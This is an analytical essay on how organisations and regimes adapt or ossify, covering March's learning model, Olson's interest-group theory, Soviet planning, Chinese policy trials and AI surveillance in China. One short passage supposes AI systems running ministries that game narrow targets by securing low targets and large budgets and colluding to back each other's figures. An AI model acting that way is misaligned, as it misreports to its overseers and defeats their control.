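In each period, a member who disagrees with an official belief in the code adopts it with probability p₁, the rate of socialisation. The code in turn learns from the members who are right about more features than it is. If most of these members disagree with the code on a feature, it switches to their view with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where p₂ is the code's rate of learning and k is the number who disagree minus the number who do not. For example, if p₂ is 0.5 and five of these members disagree with the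 code while two agree, k is 3 and the code switches with probability 87.5%.

Eventually, every member's beliefs match the code, and some of those beliefs are false. March ran the model 80 times for each setting and found that the final beliefs were more accurate when members conformed slowly. Fast conformity helps the individual at first, because the code is more accurate than the average member. But only members who disagree with the code can improve it. If a member is right where the code is wrong, and the code does not change, the chance that the member still holds the correct belief after two periods is 81% when p₁ is 0.1 and 1% when p₁ is 0.9.

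The best results came from a code that learned quickly from members who conformed slowly. When members conformed quickly, a slower code did better. For any average rate of conformity, a group that mixed fast and slow learners ended up with more knowledge than a uniform group. Before the beliefs converged, the slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners gained more knowledge from it. Members therefore have little reason to learn slowly, and a regime that punishes dissent gives them a strong reason to conform quickly.

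New members can supply the missing variety. When March replaced randomly chosen members with newcomers, the newcomers knew less on average than the people who left. Moderate turnover still improved the code if socialisation was fast, because some newcomers were right where the code was wrong. If socialisation was slow, turnover made the code worse, because members left before they had learned much.

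Turnover matters most when reality changes. March let each feature reverse with a probability of 2% per period, which changes about three of the 30 features every five periods. Without turnover, the code at first became more accurate, but the members' beliefs converged and nobody noticed the changes. The code's accuracy then fell to the level of chance, which is 15 of the 30 features. If shared beliefs freeze when they are correct on 27 features, they will on average be correct on 21 after 17 periods and 18 after 34. When a tenth of the members left each period, the code stayed moderately accurate.

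March noted that the benefit of turnover would shrink considerably if recruits already held views close to the organisation's code. A party that admits only people who can recite its doctrine could replace a tenth of its officials every year and still learn little from the newcomers. March also assumed that the code learns from the members who know most, but a ruler who promotes flatterers would learn from the wrong people.

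However, March's code contains beliefs about the world, which can be true or false, unlike terminal goals. A regime could in principle let its officials disagree about whether a canal will flood while requiring them to agree on the canal's purpose. In practice, a recruit who thinks independently about canals may also do so about the regime.

March also considered whether variable performance helps an organisation compete. It gives no advantage against a single rival, because only the average matters. Against many rivals, an organisation is more likely to come first if its results vary widely, even if its average is somewhat lower. An organisation trying not to come last does better with steady results. A ruler whose main concern is to avoid conquest may be in this last situation, which gives another reason for the reliability that Hannan and Freeman thought selection would favour.

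### Can an organisation make change routine?

Many management scholars think inertia theory understates the role of skill. *Organizational Ecology*, an overview of the field, contrasts the theory with work on dynamic capabilities, which emphasises an organisation's choice of strategy. David Teece, Gary Pisano and Amy Shuen described these capabilities in 1997 as a firm's ability to build and rearrange its skills as its environment changes. On this view, change can be a routine. A drug company, for instance, may have a reliable procedure for testing new compounds and abandoning the ones that fail.

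The Finnish newspapers partly support this reply, since making a change once made it easier to do again. But Dobrev and colleagues suggest that firms used to a certain kind of change may repeat it even when the market is stable and they would do better not to change. Explaining a firm's success by its dynamic capabilities can also be as circular as explaining a trap by a lack of adaptive capacity.

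Michael Tushman and Charles O'Reilly developed another reply, which is to explore and exploit in separate units under the same senior managers. A newspaper might keep its printing operation as it is while a small team with its own staff and budget builds a website. The theory of cascades suggests why this could work: if few rules connect the team to the rest of the newspaper, its experiments force few changes elsewhere. Separation makes the search for a better method less disruptive, but adopting one throughout the organisation remains dangerous, as when the website succeeds and the newspaper has to reorganise around it.

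### A fixed mission

Structural inertia theory does not imply that a regime's fixed mission is harmful in itself. Hannan and Freeman placed mission first among the features that are hard and dangerous to change, so an organisation that abandons its mission should be at greater risk than one that keeps it. But they also included authority and technology among these core features. A regime that keeps its terminal goal while replacing its chain of command and its weapons may be adapting its tactics, but on their theory it is taking serious risks. It would be safer to make such changes one at a time, and in parts of the state with few connections to the rest.

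In the theory, an organisation's mission is the one it states in public, which supporters use to decide whether to trust the organisation. Inertia would therefore protect the official wording and the routines built around it, but it would protect the terminal goal only as far as those routines still serve that goal.

The evidence for the theory comes from populations in which many competing organisations start and fail, such as newspapers and car makers. There are fewer states, and a government can survive failures that would bankrupt a newspaper because it can tax its subjects and forbid them to choose a competitor. Inertia in a state may therefore reflect the power of interest groups more than the advantages of reliability. A regime with no rivals at all would gain no competitive advantage from reliable routines, and no competitor would replace it when those routines stopped working.

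## Do stable societies slow down as interest groups accumulate?

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that long stability makes a country slow to change. The longer peace lasts, the more people organise to win a larger share of the country's income. Olson called their groups distributional coalitions and counted trade unions, cartels, professional bodies and industry lobbies among them. He thought that as these groups accumulate, they slow economic growth and the adoption of new technology, a condition he called institutional sclerosis. If he was right, a country whose ruler keeps order will gradually lose adaptive capacity, even if the ruler forbids no changes.

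### Why groups form slowly

Olson had already explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people with a common interest often fail to act on it. The Future of Freedom Foundation's *Power and Prosperity*, a review of his last book, illustrates this problem using the example of 100 dairy farmers in a society of a million people. If the farmers persuade the legislature to raise the price of milk by 5 cents a quart, and everyone buys two quarts, the farmers earn an extra $100,000, or $1,000 each. Lobbying costs them $10,000, or $100 each.

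A farmer who pays nothing still gets the higher price, so each would rather let the others pay, which is called free-riding. A hundred farmers can overcome this fairly easily, because they can find out who has not paid and shun them. The customers lose only 10 cents each, so hardly anyone would join a campaign to save that.

*Explaining the Rain* (Heckelman, 2007) recounts Olson's view that large groups need rewards or punishments that depend on membership, such as cheap insurance for those who join and ostracism or violence for those who don't. Arranging these takes time. According to *How Rich Countries Die* (Greenspun, 2009), Olson noted that Britain's first modern trade union formed only in 1851, about a century after the Industrial Revolution began.

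Growth benefits people whether or not they worked for it, so groups that seek growth face the same free-riding problem. A group that wins a subsidy, however, can keep it for its members. Olson therefore expected most groups that form in a stable country to be small and to seek a larger share of existing income.

### The arithmetic of a small group

Suppose that a coalition's members earn a share s of national income. They take an amount T from everyone else, and this reduces national income by L. The members bear only sL of that loss, so they come out ahead as long as

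T > sL, or L < T/s

A group with 1% of national income therefore gains from redistribution until society loses a hundred times what the group takes. If it takes $1 million and costs the country $99 million, its members bear $990,000 of the loss and are still $10,000 better off. The same group has little reason to promote growth. If it spent $1 million on a campaign that raised national income by $50 million, its members would get back only $500,000. In Resources' *Why Both the Right and the Left Have Failed*, Olson compares such groups to wrestlers fighting over the contents of a china shop.

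A group whose members earn half of national income bears about half of any loss it causes the economy, so it would stop taking more for itself when the total loss reached twice what it took. Olson called such large groups encompassing organisations and found examples in Scandinavia and West Germany. The same reasoning applies to politicians. A member of the US House of Representatives can win a project that benefits only one district, which pays about 1/435 of the cost. Greenspun uses this to explain why presidents, who answer to the whole country, keep clashing with Congress over such projects.

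Coalitions also slow a country's response to new conditions. Their members have to agree among themselves before bargaining with anyone else, so coalitions usually decide more slowly than a single person or firm would. A new technology can upset a bargain that took years to reach. In London, for example, the print unions delayed computerised typesetting at national newspapers for years because it let journalists do union members' work. Rupert Murdoch broke their hold in 1986 by moving his papers to a new plant and dismissing thousands of strikers.

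### Germany and Japan against Britain

If coalitions take decades to form, a disaster that destroys them should allow faster growth. Olson used this idea to explain why West Germany and Japan grew so quickly after the Second World War. Dictatorship, defeat and occupation had broken up many of their old unions and cartels, while Britain, with its long political stability, kept its own. By his theory, growth should be fastest when people have recently been through an upheaval but now expect stability, because constant upheaval creates new opportunities to grab wealth.

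Postwar growth rates fit Olson's theory. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that income per person grew by about 8% a year in Japan, 5% in West Germany and 2.5% in Britain between 1950 and 1973. But Japan started with less than a third of Britain's income per person, and West Germany with little more than half. Poorer countries with skilled workers can grow quickly by rebuilding and by copying methods that richer countries already use. By 1973 the three had similar incomes, and growth in Germany and Japan then slowed sharply. Catch-up predicts this slowdown, but so does Olson's theory, since new coalitions would have had time to form. The comparison therefore can't show how much the coalitions mattered.

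The war also did less damage to the coalitions than Olson supposed. *Interest associations and economic growth* (Unger and van Waarden, 1999) draws on a study of business associations in nine countries. If direct predecessors are counted, the West German associations were on average 67 years old in 1985 and the British ones 58. The Nazis had replaced voluntary associations with compulsory ones, but after the war many of the old associations returned or the compulsory ones became voluntary. War even led to new associations, because governments needed industry's help to distribute scarce materials. In the Netherlands, businesses founded 100 national trade associations in 1910–14 and 279 in 1915–19.

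However, Unger and van Waarden also found that war and dictatorship had made some organisations more encompassing. Germany had eight national union federations in 1933 and four in 1950, and the largest federation's share of union members rose from 67% to 92%. The Nazis had destroyed the older, more divided unions, which made it easier to build broad ones afterwards. By Olson's reasoning, broad unions should harm growth less than narrow ones. So he may have been right that the upheaval helped West Germany but wrong about how.

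### Do the tests support Olson?

Olson's main statistical test compared American states. He counted a state's age from the year it joined the Union, but counted former Confederate states from the end of the Civil War in 1865 because he thought Reconstruction had rebuilt their institutions. Georgia, one of the original thirteen states, therefore counts as younger than Iowa, which joined in 1846. He used labor union membership to measure coalitions. He found that older states had more union members, and that income grew more slowly both in older states and in states with more union members.

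Heckelman reviewed more than 50 works that tested the theory and concluded that they support it "generally but certainly not universally". Statistical tests and detailed single-country histories supported it about equally. A later comparison of 86 countries found that capital and productivity grew more slowly where there was more interest-group activity. Hager (2020), in *Special Interest Groups and Growth*, pooled earlier statistical tests and looked for features of the studies that could explain why their results disagreed. She concluded that the theory is too complex for statistical tests alone to settle, and that researchers also need to examine each country's institutions.

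Heckelman found that only a handful of these tests directly examined whether stable societies accumulate more groups. Most others either studied how groups affect growth or related stability to growth without measuring the groups. A correlation between a state's age and its growth could have causes other than interest groups. As Oates and Wallis (1988) point out in *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?*, Olson's data came from the 1960s, when the South was still poorer than the North and was catching up. Olson's method classified the southern states as young, so catch-up growth could account for some of the correlation.

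Most of the direct evidence is against the idea that interest groups accumulate in stable societies. *Determinants of the increase in the number of interest groups* (Bischoff 2003) found that the number of groups in 21 rich democracies followed economic development more closely than the length of political stability. Unger and van Waarden report that the number of trade unions peaked in Britain in 1920, in Sweden in 1931 and in the Netherlands in 1932. By 1985 Britain had about a quarter as many unions as at its peak, mainly because unions had merged. The average British union grew from 1,341 members in the 1890s to 26,887 in the early 1980s.

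These mergers also make union membership a poor measure of sclerosis. Ten million workers count the same whether they belong to 1,000 rival unions or to one, although Olson expected the single union to do much less harm. Having more groups may even limit their influence. If steelmakers ask for a tariff, for instance, car makers who buy steel will oppose it. Unger and van Waarden argue that an industry captures a government agency more easily when the agency deals with only one dominant organisation.

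Some interest groups also help an economy adapt. A firm that trains an apprentice may lose the worker to a rival that paid nothing for the training, so firms train too few apprentices. An association that makes all its members share the cost can solve this problem. Unger and van Waarden describe such self-regulation by business associations as a way to correct market failures and help an economy change its structure.

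More recent work applies the theory to regulation. McLaughlin and Wong, in *Estimating the Cost of Regulatory Accumulation*, used the ages of American states to estimate how much accumulated rules reduce income. Another version of the study, *The Causal Effect of Regulations on Economic Growth*, reports that 10% more restrictions reduce a typical state's yearly growth by about one-seventh, for example from 2.1% to 1.8%. The method isolates the part of regulation that a state's age predicts, so it gives the effect of regulation alone only if age affects growth in no other way. But on Olson's theory, age also strengthens unions and cartels, which can slow growth without any new regulation. The estimate may therefore include harm that regulation didn't cause.

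The evidence that narrow groups can slow growth is stronger than the evidence that stability makes them accumulate. A society can also grow slowly without collapsing. Britain, Olson's main example of sclerosis, fell behind its rivals economically but kept its political order. A ruler who cares only about staying in power might accept that result, unless a faster-growing rival became strong enough to threaten the regime.

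### Soviet ministries and factories

A dictator can ban independent unions and lobbies, which might seem to protect an autocracy from sclerosis. In his 1993 article *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson argued that a secure dictator also has an encompassing interest in the economy. A ruler who takes half of national income in tax bears half of any fall in it, so a favour to one industry that lowers national income also costs the ruler money. This holds only if the ruler expects to stay in power, because a dictator who fears losing power next year gains more by seizing whatever they can now.

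Yet the Soviet economy slowed for decades under a government that allowed no independent lobbies. Olson argued in *Power and Prosperity* (2000) that the coalitions formed inside the state. Planners set each factory's output target and gave it materials and workers, but they had to rely on managers and ministries to report what the factory could produce. A manager who understated a factory's capacity got an easier target and more supplies.

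Competition among subordinates limits this kind of deception. Suppose three factories can each make 1,000 tractors a year. If one manager reports 800 and the other two report 1,000, the planners can see that something is wrong. If all three agree to report 800, the planners can't tell. The managers are few and know one another, so by Olson's logic they can organise, but they have to do it secretly, and building trust takes time. Ministry officials may join in, since they also look better when their factories meet their targets.

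Stalin's purges made such agreements dangerous and removed many of the people who might have made them. The purges also removed people the state needed, including three of the Red Army's five marshals in the few years before Germany invaded. Under Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country from 1964 to 1982, officials kept their posts for much longer and had time to learn whom they could trust. Olson argues that the centre then lost control of more and more of the economy's output, until it could no longer make the system work.

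By Western estimates, Soviet growth fell from over 5% a year in the 1950s to about 2% in the early 1980s, which fits this account. But the country was also running out of farm workers to move into industry, getting less from each new investment and spending heavily on its military. Secret agreements leave few records, so historians cannot easily tell how much of the decline such agreements caused.

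The coalitions also resisted reform. According to Econlib's *Biography of Mancur Olson Is Now Online*, Olson thought managers and workers in large state enterprises opposed privatisation because these enterprises could not have survived in a competitive market. A government that wanted to change its economic methods while keeping its goals would have met the same opposition.

### Officials without private interests

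Soviet managers hid how much they could produce because easy targets brought them bonuses and kept them out of trouble. If it were possible to build AI systems that had no self-interest and reported honestly, a ruler who replaced such managers with them would have the information that Soviet planners lacked, without needing purges to get it.

Even selfless officials could bring the problem back if their instructions were too narrow. If a government tells the AI in charge of each ministry to meet that ministry's targets, each AI can do so more easily by securing a low target and a large budget, as Soviet managers did. Two ministries could also both benefit by supporting each other's figures. To avoid this, the ruler would have to instruct every AI to serve the whole regime's goals, even when that meant recommending the closure of its own ministry.

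Groups outside the state would still have private interests. The dairy farmers would still want a higher price for milk, and if they could not bribe or befriend the officials, they would turn to whoever writes the instructions. A single ruler with a stake in the whole economy might refuse them. But if ten people share control and each represents a tenth of the economy, each can gain from a favour to their own supporters as long as the country loses less than ten times the favour's value. Ten people can also reach a secret bargain far more easily than thousands of officials can.

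Obedient AI officials could make old favours last longer. Human officials sometimes stop enforcing a rule that no longer makes sense. An AI that faithfully followed every instruction would keep enforcing an eighty-year-old milk price until someone with authority repealed it, and the farmers would need to influence only that person to keep the price in place.

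## How has the Chinese Communist Party kept power while changing its policies?

Like the Soviet government, the Chinese Communist Party took over its country's farms and factories and put officials in charge of them. It later returned farming to families, let private firms grow until they employed most city workers, and took China into the World Trade Organization. It has ruled the mainland without a break since 1949 and is probably the strongest real case of a regime that stays in power while changing its policies.

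### Authoritarian resilience

In June 1989 the army killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands, to end pro-democracy protests centred on Tiananmen Square in Beijing. Many observers, including the American political scientist Andrew Nathan, then expected the Party to fall, as the Communist parties of eastern Europe did later that year. In *Authoritarian Resilience* (2003), Nathan tried to explain why they had been wrong. Political scientists thought authoritarian regimes were fragile because they lacked legitimacy, relied too much on force, centralised too many decisions and let personal power override rules. Nathan argued that the Party had reduced these weaknesses through institutionalisation, which mainly meant that rules increasingly constrained its leaders.

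The handover of power was the clearest example. Mao Zedong, who led the country until 1976, had one designated successor thrown into prison, where he died. Another died in a plane crash while fleeing after an alleged attempt to seize power. Deng Xiaoping, the dominant leader of the 1980s, removed two successors he had chosen himself. Hu Jintao, by contrast, waited ten years as heir apparent and took over the Party on schedule in 2002. The leadership had agreed in 1997 not to reappoint anyone over 70, and Jiang Zemin, who was 71, promised to step down in five years and did.

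Nathan saw three other changes. Promotion depended more on skill, state bodies interfered less in one another's work, and citizens had more ways to complain. In 1999 citizens brought 98,600 lawsuits against government agencies, and estimates of the share that succeeded ranged from 27% to about 40%. Individuals could use these channels, but organised groups could not. The channels also directed anger at local officials, which protected the regime as a whole.

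Gilley (2003) replied to Nathan and was more sceptical. The rules did turn out to be weak. Nathan expected the age limit to make Jiang give up command of the military too, but Jiang kept it until 2004. Xi Jinping became Party leader in 2012, and the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018. Xi began a third term as Party leader in 2022 with no obvious successor. Nathan had observed that the rules held partly because nobody had enough power to overturn them, but Xi gained that power.

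### A policy style from guerrilla war

In *Embracing Uncertainty*, Heilmann and Perry doubt that formal institutions can explain the Party's survival, because the Soviet Union and its allies had much the same ones. They point instead to habits the Party acquired during nearly thirty years of revolution before 1949. Its forces were usually weaker than their enemies and survived through secrecy, speed, surprise and constant improvisation.

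Mao and his colleagues carried these habits into government. In what Heilmann and Perry call a guerrilla policy style, top leaders set the strategic aims and leave local officials a lot of freedom in pursuing them. Leaders avoid binding commitments, distrust advice drawn from theory, and prefer methods already tried in practice. They hold on to their core objectives but will use almost any means that works, including foreign ones, which is close to a definition of tactical adaptation. Heilmann and Perry also trace adaptability to a wide range of possible responses, much as Ashby did with his law of requisite variety.

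After Stalin, the Soviet and eastern European governments mostly defended the existing order and improved it in small steps. China's leaders, by contrast, had reorganised their institutions so often that they could more easily adapt them to new economic aims.

The same style helped cause the worst famine of the twentieth century, after Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958. A government that can change course quickly can also make enormous mistakes quickly, especially when nobody can hold its leaders to account. Heilmann and Perry add that officials who pursue a single target tend to ignore side effects that appear slowly, such as pollution.

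A guerrilla past does not guarantee flexible policy. Vietnam fits the theory, since its Communists also fought a long guerrilla war, began market reforms in 1986 and still rule. But former guerrillas also founded Communist Cuba and North Korea. Those regimes have changed their economies much less and still lasted for decades, so a regime can survive for a long time without being very flexible.

### From a village to a national law

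In *Experimentation under Hierarchy*, Heilmann (2008) describes how the Party turned improvisation into a procedure in which local officials try new policies while the centre keeps final control. Typically, a local government tries a new policy, often with the quiet support of a more senior official. If the policy seems promising, a central ministry issues guidelines and names trial sites, and each site publishes its own plan. The ministry may then add more sites in waves. If it judges the trial a success, it promotes certain places as models, and eventually the central government makes the policy national.

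The end of collective farming roughly followed this path. In the 1950s the Party had merged family farms into communes, where villagers worked together for a share of the harvest. In late 1978, eighteen families in Xiaogang, a poor village in Anhui province, secretly agreed to divide the land. Each family would farm its own plot, deliver a fixed amount to the state and the collective, and keep the rest. Such arrangements violated national policy, but the province's leader, Wan Li, allowed them to continue.

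In 1980 the central leadership issued a notice that permitted household contracts in poor and remote areas. A central document in 1982 accepted them as a form of socialism, and by the end of 1983 nearly all rural households had one. The government later lengthened the contracts, first to fifteen years and then by another thirty. The legislature passed a law on rural land contracts in 2002, twenty-four years after the secret agreement. The grain harvest grew by about a third between 1978 and 1984, although higher state prices also contributed. Villages still own the land collectively, so the Party could describe the change as a new way to manage socialist property.

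According to *Bottom Up Institutional Change and Growth in China*, many of the country's major reforms began with farmers, entrepreneurs and low-level officials. Reforms from below were associated with faster productivity growth, and reforms from above with faster capital accumulation. This is only a correlation, and people may have started reforms where the gains were easiest to see.

The central government starts other trials itself. In 2011 it chose five large cities and two provinces to test a market in permits to emit carbon dioxide, and in 2021 it extended the market nationwide. A trial that gave counties more control over their finances reached 1,246 counties in more than ten waves, but it ended in 2015 without becoming national policy. The government rarely cancels a failed trial publicly and usually just stops expanding it. This lets officials drop a bad idea without admitting a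 mistake, but other places may never learn why it failed.

### What the centre learns

In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) examined how much the central government learns from these trials. They collected 19,812 official documents from 1980 to 2020 and identified 633 trials started by 98 central ministries and commissions. About 54% of the trials led to national policies. The collection leaves out local ideas that never won central support, so it understates how often new ideas fail.

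The central planning agency tells ministries to choose representative trial sites, but in 81% of the trials, the chosen places were richer on average than those left out. One reason is that ambitious local leaders wanted to take part. Leaders who took part in a successful trial were 22% more likely to be promoted, while those in a failed trial saw no such benefit. Favouritism also played a part, since a ministry assigned 29% more trials to a province after getting a minister who had worked there. Wang and Yang estimate that such conflicts of interest explain nearly half of the bias toward richer places.

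Places with recent unrest were also less likely to become trial sites, apparently because the central government did not want to risk making matters worse. The Party may therefore learn less about these places, where a bad policy would be most dangerous to it.

Local governments also made trials look better by spending about 5% more on the policy area concerned. When a policy became national, governments elsewhere did not increase their spending in the same way.

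This can mislead. Suppose a policy costs each county 2 million yuan a year and brings benefits worth 6 million in rich counties but none in poor ones. A trial in rich counties would show a net gain of 4 million per county. But if only a quarter of all counties are rich, the average benefit nationwide is 1.5 million, so adopting the policy everywhere would lose an average of half a million per county.

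A careful government could allow for this, so Wang and Yang tested whether the centre did. They looked for luck unrelated to the policy on trial, such as extra income from land sales when interest rates changed. Policies whose trial sites had been lucky were more likely to become national. Once a policy was national, places that resembled its trial sites gained more from it than other places. Wang and Yang (2025) repeat the main findings in the *Journal of Political Economy* and describe the central government as "not fully sophisticated" in how it interprets trials.

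Unlike Soviet factory managers, Chinese officials running a trial have an incentive to exaggerate their results. The trials are therefore more useful for identifying bad policies than for confirming good ones. If a policy fails even in a rich county whose leaders badly want it to succeed, it will probably fail elsewhere.

### Experimentation under Xi Jinping

Xi has concentrated authority at the centre under the slogan of "top-level design", and since 2012 an anti-corruption campaign has made local officials afraid of attracting attention. Many scholars concluded that local experimentation had declined, and Wang and Yang's count partly supports them. The central government started fewer than ten trials a year on average in the 1980s and 1990s. It started 76 in 2013, but by 2020 the yearly number had fallen by nearly half. At least part of this decline happened because ministries took direct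 control of their local branches, which made trials harder to arrange.

Heffer and Schubert (2023), in *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*, found a different trend in more than 3,000 regulations that ten city governments issued between 2010 and 2019. The share of regulations that authorised, called for or built on trials rose over the decade in nine of the ten cities. It dipped in every city at some point between 2012 and 2014 but recovered by 2016.

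Both findings can be true, because a city can issue many regulations that build on old trials while ministries start fewer new trials. Some of the increase may also come from a change in wording. Xi called for innovation in a series of speeches in 2014 and 2015, and officials who wanted to look obedient had reason to describe ordinary work as a trial.

Heffer and Schubert argue that experimentation, once optional for officials, has become compulsory. Earlier governments rewarded officials for successful trials but did not punish those who avoided them. The Party began to punish inaction in 2015, and in 2019 it told evaluators not to promote officials who lacked enterprise or avoided difficult problems, so officials now risk more by refusing to experiment than by experimenting.

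Some local officials still took the initiative. In 2013 Zhou Zhitong, who ran the commerce bureau in the southern city of Foshan, advertised government jobs for foreigners who could help attract investment. Zhou did not ask the city for approval until three months later, and in 2014 the Ministry of Commerce held Foshan up as an example. In Ganzhou, a poorer inland city, a cautious 59-year-old official also tried a new tax policy to attract foreign investors. Heffer and Schubert, who describe both cases, acknowledge that two cases cannot support large claims. One of the two researchers also worked in Foshan under Zhou's scheme, but took no part in the decisions they describe.

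The order of steps in policymaking has changed too. Tsai and Lin, in *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, describe a process for industrial policy in which the centre first publishes a document that sets the direction. Local governments then design policies to fit it and report back on their experience. *Institutionalized trial and error* similarly describes a turn toward trials governed by formal rules. Local governments can still have a large role under central direction. The Tokyo Foundation found that they led most of the trials for Made in China 2025, a national programme to upgrade manufacturing.

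A central plan does not ensure that a trial goes ahead. In October 2021 the legislature authorised the government to test a property tax in selected cities for five years. The following March, with the housing market weak, the finance ministry said conditions were not right to extend the tax to more cities that year.

Both counts of trials end by 2020, so they leave out the sudden end of the zero-COVID policy in 2022 and Xi's third term. The counts also don't measure how bold the trials are. The families at Xiaogang did something that national policy forbade, and what they did changed the whole countryside. Officials told to innovate within a central plan are less likely to try something the centre has ruled out, even if they run more trials than before.

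### Predictions of decay

Observers have predicted the end of Communist rule in China many times. In *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001), the lawyer Gordon Chang wrote that the regime would fall within five to ten years. In *China's Trapped Transition* (2006), the political scientist Minxin Pei argued instead that reform would stall halfway, because officials who profited from a partly reformed economy would block further changes and plunder the state.

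Chang was wrong, but Pei was partly right. By official figures, the economy more than tripled between 2006 and 2024, so reform had not trapped it in the way Pei expected. However, yearly growth fell from over 14% in 2007 to about 5%, and the Party has punished millions of its members in its campaign against corruption, so Pei was right that the problem was serious.

Some of those who had stressed the Party's ability to adapt also changed their minds. In 2008 the China scholar David Shambaugh called the Party a reasonably strong and resilient institution. *The Chinese Political Order* (2014) reports that he later concluded political stagnation had set in after 2009. In 2015 he wrote that the endgame of Communist rule had begun. Nathan (2009) was still surprised by the regime's resilience but compared it to a team of acrobats on a high wire, who must not slip even once. A few years later he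 wrote that experts agreed more than at any time since 1989 that this resilience was approaching its limits.

The Party was still in power in late 2026, after 77 years, longer than the Soviet Communists ruled. Its survival is strong evidence against predictions of imminent collapse, but weaker evidence against the view that the regime was in some danger. If the Party had faced a 10% risk of falling each year since 1989, its chance of lasting until 2026 would have been only 2%. With a yearly risk of 2%, the chance would have been 47%.

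We also cannot tell from the Party's survival which explanation was right. The succession rules that Nathan emphasised have broken down, and the centre now allows less of the local freedom that Heilmann and Perry emphasised, yet the Party still rules. Perhaps neither mattered as much as they thought, or perhaps the Party has not yet faced the test, which could come when Xi, who turned 73 in 2026, dies or can no longer govern. In June 1989 the Party kept power by using soldiers rather than policy trials. Nathan also listed simpler reasons for the regime's survival, including rising incomes, the recruitment of talented people into the Party and the absence of any organised alternative.

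### What stayed fixed

In March 1979, as the reforms were beginning, Deng set limits on them that became known as the Four Cardinal Principles. China would keep to the socialist road, the dictatorship of the proletariat, the leadership of the Communist Party, and Marxism–Leninism and Mao Zedong Thought. The constitution has included a version of them since 1982.

The principle of Party leadership has limited what officials can do far more than the other principles have. The Party has protected it mainly by controlling appointments. Heilmann and Perry count the ranked system of Party officials as one of the few institutions that have functioned throughout the history of the People's Republic. The Party chooses the leaders of provinces, ministries, the army and large state firms, and it forbids local governments to act together against the centre. A provincial leader whose policy trial succeeds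 can therefore expect a promotion from the Party, but has little chance of building an independent base. This control works like the fixed core in Doyle and Csete's hourglass, because the centre can let officials vary their policies as long as it can replace them.

The other principles kept their wording while their meaning changed. In the early 1950s the Party took land from landlords, and mobs killed many of them. In 1992 it adopted a "socialist market economy" as its aim. By 2002 it was openly admitting business owners, under Jiang's theory that it should represent "advanced productive forces" as well as workers and peasants, and in 2004 it amended the constitution to protect private property. Nathan describes this as abandoning utopian ideology in favour of development.

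According to the Party, communism is still its final goal and markets are a tactical adaptation. In 1987 it announced that China was in the "primary stage of socialism", which would last at least a hundred years and required economic growth first. Deng added in 1992 that planning and markets were both just economic means. Xi's record gives some support to the claim that the goal hasn't changed. Since 2012 the Party has expanded its presence inside private companies, and in 2021 it revived the slogan of "common prosperity" while restraining some of the largest technology firms.

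The Chinese Communist Party has repeatedly changed its doctrine about class and property when that helped it stay in power, but it has never risked its power to preserve that doctrine. These choices are better evidence of its aims than a goal that nobody expects to reach for a century, which is hard to tell apart from one the Party has given up. If its ultimate goal is to rule, it has kept that goal remarkably well, but if the goal was the classless society that many early members died for, the Party survived while its goal drifted.

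Mao feared that some Party leaders wanted to restore capitalism. He began the Cultural Revolution in 1966 partly to remove them, and he drove Deng from office twice. Within a few years of Mao's death, Deng was running the country, and the Party's methods of control worked as well for his aims as they had for Mao's.

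## Does today's AI make authoritarian governments more rigid?

Policy trials help the Chinese government judge its policies, but they reveal little about which citizens might turn against it. To identify them, it increasingly relies on AI, which can search camera footage, messages and travel records much faster than police officers can. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that such systems make a regime brittle. In their view, rulers who replace human judgement with fixed digital cutoffs may get better at finding individual opponents but lose the ability to sense a broad change in public mood before it leads to unrest.

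### The calibration dilemma

A system that predicts who is dangerous typically gives each person a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the police act. Lowering the threshold catches more opponents but also punishes more innocent people, who may come to resent the regime. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this tradeoff the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

The dilemma is worst when threats are rare. Suppose a system scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, and is right about 99% of the people in each group. It flags about ten real threats and about 10,000 innocent people. In general, if a share b of the population is dangerous, and the system flags a share h of dangerous people and a share f of everyone else, the share of alarms that are correct is

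bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

In the example, b is 0.00001, h is 0.99 and f is 0.01, so about one alarm in a thousand is correct. For half the alarms to be correct, f would have to fall to about one in 100,000. The police could raise the threshold until the system flagged only 1,000 innocent people, but it might then miss four of the ten threats.

### Citizens who adapt

Anastasopoulos and Lian also describe a problem they call algorithmic rigidity. A model learns from past behaviour, but people who know the police are watching change what they do. They invent slang, take different routes, leave their phones at home or move from public posts to private chats. A model trained last month may rely on signals that opponents no longer send. The regime therefore has to keep retraining it, and Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that large security bureaucracies can do this fast enough.

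Repression can also deprive a model of examples, because when people censor themselves, the data it learns from contains less useful information. Eddie Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex that Yang expects the worst failures in a crisis, when people suddenly say what they had kept to themselves and the system has few earlier examples to compare it with. A government could add posts from foreign platforms, but this helps only partly because people in China use different coded language, as Law (2026) notes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*.

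Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, also gives an example of censors adapting quickly. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion of "150 years old" rose sharply on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it. One user sent a colleague a joke about immortality on WeChat, but it never arrived. Nobody could have trained a model in advance to treat those words as sensitive. A protest slogan has to make sense to strangers to bring them onto the streets, so censors can usually learn it too, and its success depends on how many people see it before censors do.

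### Health codes and the end of zero-COVID

In China's COVID-19 health code system, officials tied a threshold directly to a penalty. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. Some people received red codes and went into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them travelling to protest about their frozen savings.

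Anastasopoulos and Lian see the events that followed as a case of "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control around sensitive moments, then abruptly loosens it and uses propaganda to try to repair the damage. Local officials had enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years under the zero-COVID policy, which aimed to stamp out every outbreak. In October 2022, banners denouncing the surveillance state and the "dictator" appeared on a Beijing bridge. In November, protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without using forbidden words. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping easing of restrictions since the pandemic began, and senior officials stressed that the virus had weakened. Meanwhile, the authorities detained or pressured some of the protesters.

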